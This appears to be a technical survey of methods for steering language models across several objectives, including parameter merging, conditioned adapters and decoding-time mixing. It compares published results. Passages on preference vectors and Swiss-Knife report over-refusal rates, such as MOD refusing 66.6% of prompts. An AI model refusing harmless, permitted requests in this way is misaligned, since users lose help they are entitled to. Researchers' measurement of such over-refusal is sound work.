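The method works with RLHF, DPO and supervised fine-tuning. RLHF uses a reward model for each objective. DPO uses a separate set of labelled pairs for each objective and combines the losses using the weighting. MO-ODPO instead combines reward scores first, then picks a single winner from each pair of responses. Supervised fine-tuning uses a separate set of example responses for each objective.

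Zhong and colleagues also tried two ways of combining objectives, the usual weighted sum and the Tchebycheff method. The Tchebycheff method sets an ideal score zᵢ for each objective and minimises the largest weighted shortfall, wᵢ(zᵢ − Jᵢ), where Jᵢ is the model's score on objective i. It can find compromises that no weighted sum picks, such as the (5,5) model among three that score (9,2), (5,5) and (2,9). With an ideal of (10,10) and equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 2.5 for the (5,5) model and 4 for each of the others, so the method picks it.

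In practice, the choice between a weighted sum and Tchebycheff made little difference. With DPO on Llama-2, their hypervolumes were 0.337 and 0.334. The theory in the same paper helps explain this. A model that can represent any mixture of responses can also choose at random between two compromises on either side of a dent in the front, which fills in the region a weighted sum would miss. With RLHF, the Tchebycheff method also requires the highest possible reward, which is hard to determine.

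Zhong and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained Panacea model recovers essentially the whole Pareto front under either method. The proof assumes that a single model can reach the best combined score at every weighting, and that it can represent any distribution over responses. They consider both assumptions easy to satisfy. The first is a strong assumption, because developers mainly want to know whether one small adapter can be optimal at every weighting. The theorem shows that Panacea's training objective is the right one, but only experiments can show how close a trained model gets to the front.

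### Panacea with two to ten objectives

The experiments compare Panacea with merged specialists. The two-objective tests use helpfulness and harmlessness, and the first three-objective tests add conciseness. The rest use response styles, up to ten at once: humorous, philosophical, sycophantic, helpful, concise, creative, formal, expert, pleasant and uplifting. The numbers are hypervolumes on different scales, so they are comparable only within a row.

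| Objectives | Model and training | Merged specialists | Panacea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Llama-1, RLHF | 517 | 915 |
| 2 | Llama-2, RLHF | 519 | 840 |
| 2 | Llama-1, DPO | 0.319 | 0.322 |
| 2 | Llama-2, DPO | 0.318 | 0.337 |
| 3 | Llama-2, RLHF | 13,519 | 17,097 |
| 3 | Llama-2, DPO | 0.171 | 0.177 |
| 3 styles | Llama-3, supervised | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 5 styles | Llama-3, supervised | 0.08 | 0.33 |
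| 10 styles | Llama-3, supervised | 0.01 | 0.12 |

With two objectives, Panacea's lead is 62 to 77% under RLHF but only 1 to 6% under DPO. However, the RLHF scores rate responses that the models wrote, while the DPO scores are the share of existing response pairs that the models rank correctly. In the first RLHF test, Panacea also beat eleven models that were each trained for one weighting. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the objectives helping one another during training.

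Much of Panacea's twelvefold lead with ten styles comes from the way volume grows with dimension. A ten-dimensional cube with a volume of 0.12 has sides of about 0.81, and one with a volume of 0.01 has sides of about 0.63. The lead is therefore equivalent to a still substantial gain of roughly 30% on each objective, compared with about 20% with three styles. The scores come from the models' losses on example responses that Llama-3 wrote when prompted for each style, so they don't directly measure whether Panacea's own responses were funny or formal.

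The way Zhong and colleagues merged the specialists may also have favoured Panacea. Each specialist's adapter is a product of three matrices, and they averaged the three separately before multiplying them. With two specialists weighted equally, each adapter enters the result at one eighth of its strength instead of a half. The result also includes products that mix the two specialists' matrices. With ten specialists, the fraction falls to one thousandth. This would do little harm if the specialists' matrices had stayed similar, but it could do much more if they had drifted apart.

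Lee and colleagues found in 2026 that their prompted model dominated Panacea on dialogue tasks, with both methods using Llama-2 7B. Their method also adjusts which weightings it trains on during training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of putting the weighting in the prompt. Still, it shows that prompting can give a better front than Wang and colleagues' results with small T5 models suggest.

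### Turning the weighting into a learned prefix

*COS-DPO*, by Ren, Xiao and colleagues, supplies the weighting in a third way, between writing it as text in the prompt and changing the parameters. A language model converts each input token into a vector before processing it. COS-DPO puts eight extra vectors in front of the prompt's vectors and uses the weighting to adjust them.

Two small networks each take the weighting and produce a matrix. Multiplying the two matrices gives a mask with one number for every entry of the eight vectors, and the model multiplies each entry by its number. Training adjusts the vectors, the small networks and a LoRA adapter. Since the mask varies continuously with the weighting, the model can receive 0.63 as easily as 0.6, without interpreting digits as text. The language model's own parameters are the same at every weighting.

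At each training step, COS-DPO draws a random weighting and minimises the weighted sum of the DPO losses, one per objective, as Panacea does in its DPO version.

Ren and colleagues also show how to change the strength of the KL penalty after training. The DPO loss depends on β multiplied by the difference between the tuned model's score for a response and the reference model's score. If β doubles and the difference halves, the loss stays the same. A developer can therefore get the best model for twice the penalty by averaging the two models' scores, without training again. CLP's adjustable penalty is based on similar reasoning but averages parameters instead. Ren and colleagues demonstrated this control on a search-ranking task, not on a language model.

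The COS-DPO paper tests its method on two objectives from a safety dataset, using the small GPT-2 model and the seven-billion-parameter Alpaca. On GPT-2, the hypervolume was 0.194 for COS-DPO, 0.184 for merged specialists and 0.177 for per-weighting models. On Alpaca, COS-DPO and the per-weighting models both reached 0.169, and merged specialists reached 0.143. Training on Alpaca took 2.4 hours for COS-DPO, 4.8 hours for the two specialists and 26 hours for the eleven per-weighting models. These hypervolumes come from losses on existing response pairs, not from scores of newly written responses. None of the rival methods in the language-model tests took the weighting as text, so it is unclear whether the learned prefix works better than writing "0.8" in the prompt.

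## How are specialist models merged into one by averaging their parameters?

CLP jointly trains the copies that it averages, while parameter merging applies the same formula to separately trained models. Rame and colleagues introduced this approach for multiple rewards in 2023 and called it rewarded soups, after "model soups", an earlier technique that averages fine-tuned versions of a model to improve accuracy.

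### Rewarded soups

The method has three steps:

1. Start from one pre-trained model and fine-tune a separate copy for each objective, using only that objective's reward.
2. Choose merging proportions λ₁, …, λ_m that add up to 1, and compute θ = λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_mθ_m, where θᵢ holds the parameters of specialist i.
3. Generate responses with θ, which is an ordinary model of the original size.

The proportions λ are chosen after the specialists are trained, so a user can change them without more training. The simplest choice is to set λ equal to the reward weighting, but a developer can also try several values on held-out prompts and keep the one with the highest weighted sum of rewards. In an image-captioning experiment, Rame and colleagues found that both methods came close to the best available λ.

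The best merging proportions λ can differ from the reward weights w because some rewards may be more sensitive to parameter changes than others. Suppose each reward falls with the squared distance from its own specialist, at a rate hᵢ. The best λᵢ is then proportional to wᵢhᵢ. If two rewards have equal weights but the second falls four times as fast, the best λ is (0.2, 0.8).

### Why an average of two networks can still work

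Averaging the parameters of two neural networks usually gives a bad network. Suppose one neuron in a network responds to questions and another to insults. A second network, trained from a different random start, could do the same job with the two neurons in the opposite order. In the average of the two networks, each neuron responds equally to questions and insults, so the later layers can't distinguish questions from insults.

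Starting every specialist from the same pre-trained model mostly avoids this problem, because fine-tuning makes fairly small changes and each neuron tends to keep its role. For small changes, a network's output also moves almost in proportion to the change in its parameters, so the model halfway between two specialists predicts nearly the average of what they predict. Rame and colleagues show that the error in this approximation shrinks with the square of the distance between the specialists. In their captioning experiment, averaging the predictions directly worked better than averaging the parameters, but it required running two networks.

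The property that makes merging possible is called linear mode connectivity. As *Self-Soupervision* (2026) defines it, two models have this property if, for every λ between 0 and 1, the merged model is at least as accurate as the same weighted average of the two models' accuracies. Rame and colleagues extended the definition to several rewards and based their method on two working hypotheses:

- For every λ and every reward R_k, the merged model scores at least the weighted average of the specialists' scores: R_k(Σλᵢθᵢ) ≥ ΣλᵢR_k(θᵢ).
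- The merged models together cover the Pareto front, so some λ reaches every trade-off on it.

The first hypothesis is fairly modest. If two specialists score 4 and 8 for harmlessness, an equal merge has to score at least 6, the average score from choosing between them by coin toss for each prompt. The second hypothesis is much stronger. It is that no model the same training procedure could produce would beat the merged models, and later work proved that this can fail.

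It is also unclear how far a shared starting model guarantees that merging will work. Rame and colleagues doubled the length of fine-tuning on two tasks, found that merging still worked, and concluded that a shared start was the only condition. The more recent *Diffract* (2026), however, reports mixed results for models that continued pre-training on different kinds of data, such as mathematics and instructions, and were then averaged in pairs. When the shared starting model had seen only 20 billion tokens, the merged models did worse than the weighted average of the two originals' performance. With 400 billion tokens they about matched it, and with 4 trillion they beat it, clearly so at seven billion parameters. This suggests that merging should suit today's large, heavily trained models better than small ones. Even so, the merged models did worse than models trained directly on a mixture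 of the data.

*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) gives an example where starting from the same model was not enough. It compares versions of one reasoning model trained with different methods. As the parameters moved gradually from one version to another, the error on maths answers changed smoothly for two pairs. For a third pair, which included a version trained with DPO, the error jumped once the mixture passed the halfway point. The error measure penalises DPO's longer answers, but according to the paper, length doesn't explain the whole jump.

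### Two training runs against many

The main language-model experiments by Rame and colleagues used LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from 2023, with a LoRA adapter for each reward. On two summarisation tasks, one reward model favoured complete summaries and the other factual ones. The researchers compared the front from merging two specialists with the front from a series of models, each trained for one reward weighting. In their version of hypervolume, lower is better.

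| Task | Merged specialists | Per-weighting models |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit summaries | 1.176 | 1.186 |

Merging the models from two training runs roughly matched a set of models that took much more compute to train, doing about 8% worse on news and 1% better on Reddit posts. Rame and colleagues suggest that merging sometimes does better because averaging also reduces some of the noise from individual training runs.

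However, these were fairly easy tests. For answering questions and acting as an assistant, the reward models all measured whether a response was adequate and differed mainly in how they had been built, so the objectives hardly conflicted. In the image experiments, merging compared best with models trained separately for each weighting when the rewards were similar. It did worse when a reward was added that tended to fall as image quality rose. Rame and colleagues expect poor results when rewards are fully opposed, since the specialists' parameters then move further apart. This is a serious limitation because users need adjustable models most when their objectives conflict.

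### Personalized Soups

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, tested merging on preferences that contradict each other. They used six preferences in three opposed pairs.

| Pair | First preference | Second preference |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | An elementary school student can easily understand it | Only a PhD student in the field could understand it |
| Informativeness | Concise and to the point | Very informative, with all the background |
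| Style | Friendly, witty and funny | Unfriendly |

Each simulated user picked one preference from each of three pairs, which gives eight combinations. Jang and colleagues started with Tulu-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B that can follow instructions. A larger model wrote candidate responses to 10,000 prompts, and GPT-4 chose the response that better fitted a given preference. Jang and colleagues trained reward models on these choices, then used reinforcement learning to train six specialists, one for each preference. For a user who wanted an expert, concise and friendly response, they merged the three matching specialists.

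The main baseline was a single model with the three chosen preferences written in its prompt. Jang and colleagues trained it on all eight combinations of preferences, using the average of the three reward scores. It is a conditioned model, although it receives the preferences as three sentences rather than a list of numbers.

They compared the methods on 50 open-ended prompts. A judge decided which response in each pair was better on each of the three preferences. On each preference, a method scored 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, and it won the comparison if its total was positive. The win rates leave out ties.

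| Judge | Comparisons | Merging won | Prompted model won | Ties | Merging's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 400 | 174 | 154 | 72 | 53.04% |
| Human crowdworkers | 240 | 67 | 86 | 87 | 43.79% |

GPT-4 preferred merging, while people preferred the prompted model, 56.21% to 43.79%. Neither result is strong evidence. If the two methods were equally good, a gap as large as GPT-4's would occur by chance about 30% of the time, and one as large as the human judges' about 15% of the time. The real uncertainty is larger because these calculations treat every comparison as independent, but the same prompts recur under different combinations.

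GPT-4's preference for merging also came mostly from one combination. For expert, concise and unfriendly responses, merging won 25 comparisons and lost 10, which accounts for 15 of its overall lead of 20. The human judges slightly preferred the prompted model on this combination, 10 to 7.

The human result probably deserves more trust, since GPT-4 also supplied the preference labels used to train both methods. But the experiment doesn't show that either method is better, or even that GPT-4 and people systematically disagree. It does support the weaker claim that merging can combine several traits, since merged models won about 60% of their decided comparisons with the original Tulu-7B, according to both GPT-4 and the human judges. When Jang and colleagues added two more styles and retrained the prompted model on all 16 combinations, GPT-4 preferred merging 59% of the time, but they report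 no human check of that result.

Jang and colleagues used the 50 test prompts to decide which checkpoint of each model to keep, which may have made the trained models look better than they are. They also treated each preference as either on or off, so the experiment doesn't show how smoothly merging can vary the strength of a quality.

Some of the merged models' responses were also plainly bad. When asked whether a banana is a fruit or a herb, the model merged to be elementary, concise and friendly ended its answer with "Don't be a herhang goiter, just eat the banana!"

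### Training the ingredients on mixed rewards

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, argue that specialists make poor ingredients because each one ignores the other objectives during training. They illustrate this with a model that has only two parameters, x and y, and two rewards:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²
r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The specialist for r₁ is at (1, 1) and the one for r₂ is at (3, −1). Merging them with equal weights gives (2, 0), where the weighted sum is −3.5. The best point is (2, −0.6), where the weighted sum is −2.6. With the best choice of λ, the merge uses proportions of 2/7 and 5/7 and scores about −2.86. No choice of λ can reach the best point, because that point doesn't lie on the line between the specialists. The second reward is four times as sensitive to y as to x, so the best point is closer to the second specialist in y than in x, but merging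 has to use the same proportions for both.

Bone Soups therefore trains its ingredients, called backbone models, on mixtures of the rewards. In the example, one backbone uses 0.4r₁ + 0.6r₂ and the other 0.6r₁ + 0.4r₂. Their best points are about (2.2, −0.71) and (1.8, −0.45). Averaging them equally gives (2, −0.58), which scores almost exactly −2.6. The backbones are much closer to the target than the specialists, so the line between them passes near it.

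The merging proportions then need correcting, because a backbone already contains some of each objective. If B is the matrix whose columns are the weightings used to train the backbones, a user's weighting w requires proportions

λ = B⁻¹w.

If the backbones use weightings of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), a user who wants (0.6, 0.4) needs them merged in proportions of (0.75, 0.25), since 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6. A user who wants (0.9, 0.1) needs (1.5, −0.5), which extrapolates past the first backbone, away from the second. Backbones that are close together therefore merge into good compromises, but extreme weightings depend on this extrapolation. Without the correction to the proportions, the merged models did worse than ordinary merged specialists on one of three question-answering trade-offs and only slightly better on the other two.

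Xie and colleagues use the same mixing share for every backbone. They choose it from 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 by running 20% of the full training for each value and comparing hypervolumes. After merging, they move the model a little further from the reference model, by an amount chosen on validation data.

On Llama-2 7B, they obtained these hypervolumes, where higher is better:

| Trade-off | Merged specialists | Bone Soups |
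|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.06 | 1.24 |
| Helpfulness and humour | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Faithfulness and human preference, in summaries | 0.61 | 1.12 |

Some of the improvement may come from that last step away from the reference model, which could also help ordinary merged specialists. All scores in the table come from reward models. Bone Soups also came out ahead when Xie and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge on one question-answering trade-off, but they ran no human evaluation.

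Another way to bring the ingredients closer together is to train more of them. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, trained Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and harmlessness at weightings from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. For weightings in between, they merged the two nearest models and compared the results with models trained directly for those weightings. Merging helped, as did using the nearest trained model, but neither reliably matched direct training. Close ingredients therefore don't guarantee a good merge. One possible reason is that Tsoi and Dönmez averaged the matrices of each LoRA adapter separately, as Zhong and colleagues did when they compared merging with Panacea.

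### Merging repeatedly during training

Specialists drift apart because they are merged only when training ends. Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, merge the specialists every m steps and restart each one from the merged model. If m is the full length of training, the method is rewarded soups. If m is 1, every specialist takes a single step from the same point before merging. With ordinary gradient steps, averaging the results is then the same as taking one step on the weighted sum of the rewards, so the method becomes per-weighting training.

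The idea is to give the specialists enough time to learn something distinct but not enough to drift too far apart. Ghari and colleagues tested this with three equally weighted objectives on each of three tasks. The numbers below are average scores, comparable only within a row.

| Task | Per-weighting model | Specialists merged once | Specialists merged repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing small molecules | 1.291 | 1.306 | 1.402 |
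| Designing DNA sequences | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.593 |
| Summarising Reddit posts | 0.453 | 0.473 | 0.485 |

For summarization with a three-billion-parameter Llama model, merging every 40 steps in a 160-step run improved results by about 2.5% over merging once. The gains were larger for molecules and DNA.

However, repeated merging gives up the main advantage of rewarded soups. The merging proportions affect training, so a developer has to choose them in advance and rerun the whole process for a very different weighting. CLP avoids this by drawing a new weighting at each step and keeping the copies separate. Ghari and colleagues' results therefore support the claim that drift harms merged specialists more strongly than the claim that repeated merging is a good way to cover a Pareto front.

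### Adding differences between opposed models

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, change what gets merged. For each objective, they train one model with DPO on the usual pairs of better and worse responses and a second model on the same pairs with the labels swapped. One learns to be helpful, for example, and the other to be unhelpful. Subtracting the second model's parameters from the first's gives a "preference vector" for helpfulness, φ_help. The final model is

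θ = θ_base + η_help φ_help + η_harm φ_harm,

where θ_base is the starting model, φ_harm is the vector for harmlessness and each η sets the strength of an objective. These strengths don't have to add up to 1, so a user can increase both, or make one negative to reverse its effect. Liang and colleagues used 1 for both in their main tests.

Neither preference vectors nor merged specialists did better on both helpfulness and harmlessness when the two methods were compared on three models of three to eight billion parameters. GPT-4o, as judge, rated the preference-vector models more helpful but less harmless in all three cases. With the eight-billion-parameter Llama, for instance, the preference-vector model scored 6.09 for helpfulness and 8.04 for harmlessness, while the merged specialists scored 5.81 and 8.60. In a separate human evaluation of four methods, preference vectors won 77.5% of comparisons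 on helpfulness and merged specialists 38.4%, but merged specialists led on harmlessness, 58.6% to 52.2%.

The two approaches in this comparison also differ in training method, since the merged specialists came from reinforcement learning and the preference vectors from DPO. On harmless questions, the merged specialists refused to answer 18.9% of the time and the preference-vector model 10.1%. But when Liang and colleagues built preference vectors with reinforcement learning instead, the refusal rate rose to 69.8%. DPO may therefore account for much of the apparent improvement over merged specialists.

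A better test of the subtraction leaves out the models with swapped labels and merges only the shifts towards helpfulness and harmlessness. On the eight-billion-parameter model, this lowered the helpfulness score from 2.00 to 1.45 and the harmlessness score from 3.25 to 1.27. Liang and colleagues conclude that the reversed models contribute useful information, and they note that the helpful and unhelpful shifts are not exact opposites, with a cosine similarity of about −0.71 rather than −1. But if the two shifts are about equally long, subtracting one from the other also makes a vector about 1.85 times as long as either. Some of the gain could therefore come from a larger step in the same direction, which a larger η would provide without training a second model.

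### One merged model with a small adjustable part

Rewarded soups has to keep every specialist in storage, because a different weighting needs a different average. Chen and Kwok (2024), in *Pareto Merging*, merge the specialists once and then learn a small correction that depends on the weighting. For each matrix in the network they use

W(w) = W_merged + Aᵀ(w₁G₁ + … + w_mG_m)B,

where A and B are thin matrices that all objectives share and each Gᵢ is a small square matrix for one objective. If the square matrices are 16 by 16, another objective adds only 256 numbers per matrix. This is close to Panacea's adapter, except that Chen and Kwok start from finished specialists and Panacea trains the whole adapter from the beginning.

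At each training step, the method draws a random weighting and adjusts A, B and the Gᵢ to do well under it. One version needs no data and favours merged models that stay close to the specialists. Another uses unlabelled examples and rewards confident predictions, which tend to be more accurate.

Chen and Kwok tested this on image classifiers, where each objective was accuracy on a different dataset. Merging two models gave a better front than rewarded soups and required storing 114 million parameters instead of 227 million. Merging eight was harder. The separate specialists had a mean accuracy of 90.5%, while averaging their parameters gave 65.8%. AdaMerging, an existing method that uses unlabelled data to choose the merging proportions, reached 80.1%, and adding the adjustable part raised this to 84.9% with equal weights.

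At equal weights, the version without data raised accuracy only from 69.1% to 69.2%, so most of the benefit depends on having a useful training signal. Chen and Kwok left language models for future work. Confidence in a prediction is a poor measure of whether a response is helpful or harmless, so a language-model version would probably need to generate responses and score them with reward models. That would require much of the training computation that merging is meant to avoid.

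## How are specialist models mixed while the text is being generated?

Decoding-time mixing keeps the specialists separate, unlike parameter merging, and combines their predictions for each new token (a word or word fragment). The KL penalty used in training is a reason to multiply the specialists' probabilities rather than average them.

### Why multiplication is the right operation

Take one prompt and all the possible responses to it. Fine-tuning for a reward R with a KL penalty of strength β looks for the probabilities π(y) that maximise

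Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)],

where π₀ is the reference model and both sums run over every response y. The probabilities have to add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another must therefore gain nothing, which means that the benefit of extra probability is the same for all responses. That benefit is the derivative, R(y) − β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] − β. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π(y) gives

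π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal tuned model is thus the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(R/β) and then rescaled. If β is 0.5, a response that scores one point more than another becomes 7.4 times more likely relative to it than before. If β is 2, the factor is only 1.6.

The formula also works in reverse. Anyone who has a specialist πᵢ and the reference model can recover the reward that the specialist was trained on, up to a constant:

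Rᵢ(y) = β log[πᵢ(y)/π₀(y)] + constant.

The constant is the same for every response to the prompt, so it doesn't affect which response is better. Adding up the recovered rewards according to a weighting w, and putting the sum back into the formula for the ideal model, gives

π_w(y) ∝ π₀(y) × [π₁(y)/π₀(y)]^w₁ × … × [π_m(y)/π₀(y)]^w_m = π₁(y)^w₁ × … × π_m(y)^w_m.

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The reference model cancels out because the entries of w add up to 1. The ideal model for any weighting can therefore be computed from the ideal specialists, without further training or reward models.

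This mixing rule assumes that all the specialists share the same reference model and the same penalty β, and that each is the true optimum for its reward. If the penalties differ, objective i has an influence proportional to wᵢ/βᵢ. A harmlessness specialist trained with half the penalty of the helpfulness specialist would therefore have twice the influence, relative to helpfulness, that the user asked for.

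### From whole responses to single tokens

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns this formula into a method called multi-objective decoding (MOD). The formula is difficult to use directly because it applies to complete responses, and computing Z would require summing the product over every response the models could write.

They get around this in two steps. First, they stop trying to sample from the ideal model and look only for the response with the highest product, which is the same whatever Z is. They prove that this response solves a sensible problem of its own: among all responses whose weighted reward reaches a certain threshold, it is the one that the reference model finds most probable. Second, they search for it greedily. At each position, MOD picks the token s that maximises

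π₁(s)^w₁ × … × π_m(s)^w_m,

where πᵢ(s) is the probability that specialist i gives to s after the prompt and the text so far. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum, so in practice MOD adds up the specialists' raw next-token scores in the proportions of the weighting.

Suppose a user asks which animals are fun to hunt, and the first token of the response can only be "Deer", "Check" (as in "Check your local laws") or "Sorry". The second and third columns below show invented probabilities from two specialists. The remaining columns show the mixture at three weightings, rescaled so that each column adds up to 1. Each weighting lists the helpfulness weight first.

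| Token | Helpfulness specialist | Harmlessness specialist | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 0.70 | 0.05 | **0.54** | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Check | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.35 | **0.45** | 0.42 |
| Sorry | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.26 | **0.47** |

At equal weighting, "Check" scores √(0.25 × 0.35) = 0.296, or 0.45 after dividing by the total for the three tokens. "Check" is neither specialist's most likely first token, but both give it a reasonable probability, and multiplication lowers the score of any token that either specialist gives a low probability. Averaging would have given "Deer" 0.375 and "Check" 0.30, so the mixture would have started listing animals.

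After choosing a token, MOD appends it to the text that every specialist sees and repeats the step.

The greedy search is an approximation because it scores each token without considering what comes next. Two specialists may both give an opening high probability but then favor incompatible continuations. Every complete response with that opening then has a low product, so the exact formula would avoid it, but the token rule chooses it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working token by token may lower quality.

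The formula also depends on the penalty used in training. Some methods replace the KL penalty with a different measure of distance from the reference model, and Shi and colleagues derive a mixing rule for several of these. With the forward KL divergence, for example, the product becomes a weighted harmonic mean, which gives an even lower score to a token to which one specialist assigns a low probability.

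### What MOD achieved in 2024

Merging requires specialists with the same architecture and starting model, while MOD requires only a shared vocabulary, so that the specialists' probabilities refer to the same tokens.

Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Llama-2 7B specialists for summaries and dialogue. On Reddit summaries, with one reward for quality and one for faithfulness, MOD's front was generally outside the fronts of both merged specialists and models trained for each weighting. On dialogue, with helpfulness, harmlessness and humour as objectives, MOD clearly beat merging on every pair, and its overall reward was 12.8% higher when all three counted equally. However, the models trained for each weighting did better than MOD on harmlessness against humour. In a test with Alpaca-7B specialists trained by DPO, MOD was slightly behind models trained for each weighting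 with a DPO variant.

MOD also accepts weightings with negative entries, as long as the entries add up to 1. Merging produced no meaningful text with such weightings.

The most ambitious test combined three models that other researchers had trained: a 7B model for coding, a 13B model for safety and a 13B model for general user preferences. The weightings in the table follow that order.

| Model | General reasoning | Maths | Coding | Toxicity (lower is better) |
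|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 7B | 49.1 | 33.0 | 41.7 | 5.0 |
| Safety, 13B | 48.3 | 45.5 | 26.2 | 0.0 |
| General preferences, 13B | 49.4 | 49.5 | 27.4 | 1.1 |
| Mixture at (0.33, 0.33, 0.34) | 55.7 | 48.5 | 22.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixture at (0.57, 0.10, 0.33) | 55.0 | 49.0 | 35.4 | 0.6 |
| Mixture at (0.75, 0.10, 0.15) | 53.0 | 44.0 | 45.1 | 0.6 |

The last mixture beats the coding model on all four tests, and every mixture is better at reasoning than any of the three models alone. But the even mixture is worse at coding than any of the models in it, so a mixture's score can fall outside the range of its parts' scores. The derivation is of little help in this test because it assumes a common reference model, which a 7B and a 13B model can't share, and because the coding model came from supervised fine-tuning with no explicit reward. Shi and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning implicitly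 optimises some reward, which is plausible but hard to check.

### Specialists that pull harder than they should

A later test was much less favourable to MOD. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, September 2026) trained specialists for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness on Qwen2.5-7B, and had a larger Qwen model judge the responses at seven weightings. MOD refused 66.6% of the prompts, while the model without any specialists refused 29.9%. MOD's hypervolume was 0.163, against 0.506 for merged specialists.

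The mixing rule can't account for the whole gap. With all the weight on helpfulness, MOD and merging both reduce to the helpfulness specialist alone, so they should score about the same. But MOD scored 0.494 overall and merging scored 0.688, and the gap was even larger with all the weight on honesty. The methods must have differed in some other way, perhaps in how they picked tokens.

The same experiments give better evidence about the scale of the rewards. In Karmakar and colleagues' own method, a small model proposes seven possible next steps of a response, and each specialist scores every step by how much more probable it is under the specialist than under the starting model. This score is the reward recovered in the derivation above, averaged over the tokens. The harmlessness specialist's scores varied about six times as much between candidates as the honesty specialist's, so an equal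 weighting gave harmlessness about 52% of the influence, helpfulness 39% and honesty only 9%.

To correct this, Karmakar and colleagues standardise each specialist's scores across the seven candidates before applying the weighting. Without this step, the overall score fell from 0.741 to 0.524, and honesty fell most, as expected from the calculation. Standard MOD does not standardise the scores, so its weightings are probably distorted in the same way whenever one specialist has moved further from the reference model than another.

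Even with the correction, the method was barely steerable. The correlation between the requested weight on an objective and the score on that objective was only 0.21, which is not statistically significant with so few weightings. The method's hypervolume was high, at 0.580, because its responses were good, but they differed little from one weighting to another.

### Guiding a frozen model with smaller reward models

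MOD runs one specialist per objective, each a full-sized model with or without an adapter. Training several specialists from a very large model may take too much compute, so another group of methods keeps the large model unchanged and trains small models to steer it.

MOD itself has a version of this. Shi and colleagues suggest tuning small specialists from a small reference model and multiplying the large model's probability for each token by

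π₁(s)^w₁ × … × π_m(s)^w_m / π₀(s),

with all the probabilities in this expression coming from small models. The ratio isolates what fine-tuning changed and applies the change to the large model.

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, train the steering models for that job directly. An ordinary reward model is awkward to use during generation because it scores only finished responses. Asking it to score half a sentence gives unreliable numbers, and finishing the response for every candidate token takes far too long. GenARM therefore uses a language model as the reward model and defines the reward of a response as its log-probability under that model:

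r(y) = log ρ(y₁) + log ρ(y₂) + … ,

where ρ(y_t) is the probability that the reward model gives to token t after the prompt and the earlier tokens. Each token thus gets its own reward. Training uses pairs of better and worse responses, as for an ordinary reward model, and pushes the total for the better response above that for the worse one. Xu and colleagues call this an autoregressive reward model.

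Subtracting a number that depends only on the prompt turns any reward into a log-probability. This changes neither the ranking of responses nor the ideal tuned model, so requiring rewards to be log-probabilities is not restrictive.

To generate text for several objectives, GenARM trains one reward model for each and picks tokens with probability proportional to

π_base(s) × ρ₁(s)^(w₁/β) × … × ρ_m(s)^(w_m/β),

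where π_base is the frozen large model. This is the KL-penalised optimum again, applied token by token, so it involves the same approximation as MOD.

Xu and colleagues tested this with Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and harmlessness, with GPT-4 as the judge. GenARM produced a better front than merged specialists did, and one comparable to that of models trained separately for each weighting. The same 7B reward models could also steer a frozen 65B model along both objectives. In a single-objective test, guiding a 70B model with a 7B reward model achieved more than 70% of the improvement expected from training the 70B model with DPO.

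In the two-objective test, Xu and colleagues kept the helpfulness coefficient plus 0.2 times the harmlessness coefficient equal to 1, instead of making the two coefficients sum to 1 as in an ordinary weighting. The harmlessness coefficient could therefore go as high as 5. Developers who use GenARM may have to work out how the reward models' scales compare.

### One reward model for all weightings

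GenARM trains its reward models separately, like ordinary specialists, and does not train them to work together. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with a single reward model that takes the weighting as an input. This conditioned model guides the large model, which stays frozen.

PARM conditions the reward model on the weighting w through its adapter. Each adapted matrix is W₀ + sBM(w)A, where B and A are thin matrices as in LoRA, s is a scaling factor, and M(w) is an 8 by 8 matrix between them. Half of the adapter's rank uses a 4 by 4 block of M that is the same for all weightings, and the other half uses a 4 by 4 block that a small linear layer computes from w. Panacea's adapter, where the weighting sets the strengths of separate pieces, is the special case in which M is diagonal. As in Panacea's DPO version, each training step draws a random weighting and applies it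 to the objectives' losses.

*UniARM*, by Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026, not the Bone Soups group), uses the weighting differently from PARM. PARM still has parameters that belong to particular objectives, and Xie and colleagues suspect that these become entangled with the shared ones. Their adapter extracts one set of features for all objectives, then scales and shifts every feature by amounts that depend on the weighting. To compute these amounts, UniARM represents each objective's written description as a vector and averages the vectors according to the weighting. It also adds a second training loss, computed on response pairs labelled by their total weighted score.

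Both papers test the methods on helpfulness and harmlessness with Alpaca-7B, and both report hypervolumes.

| Method | 2025 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Merged specialists | 69.8 | 68.5 |
| MOD | 90.0 | 88.7 |
| GenARM | 99.3 | 97.7 |
| PARM | 113.4 | 109.0 |
| UniARM | – | 129.2 |

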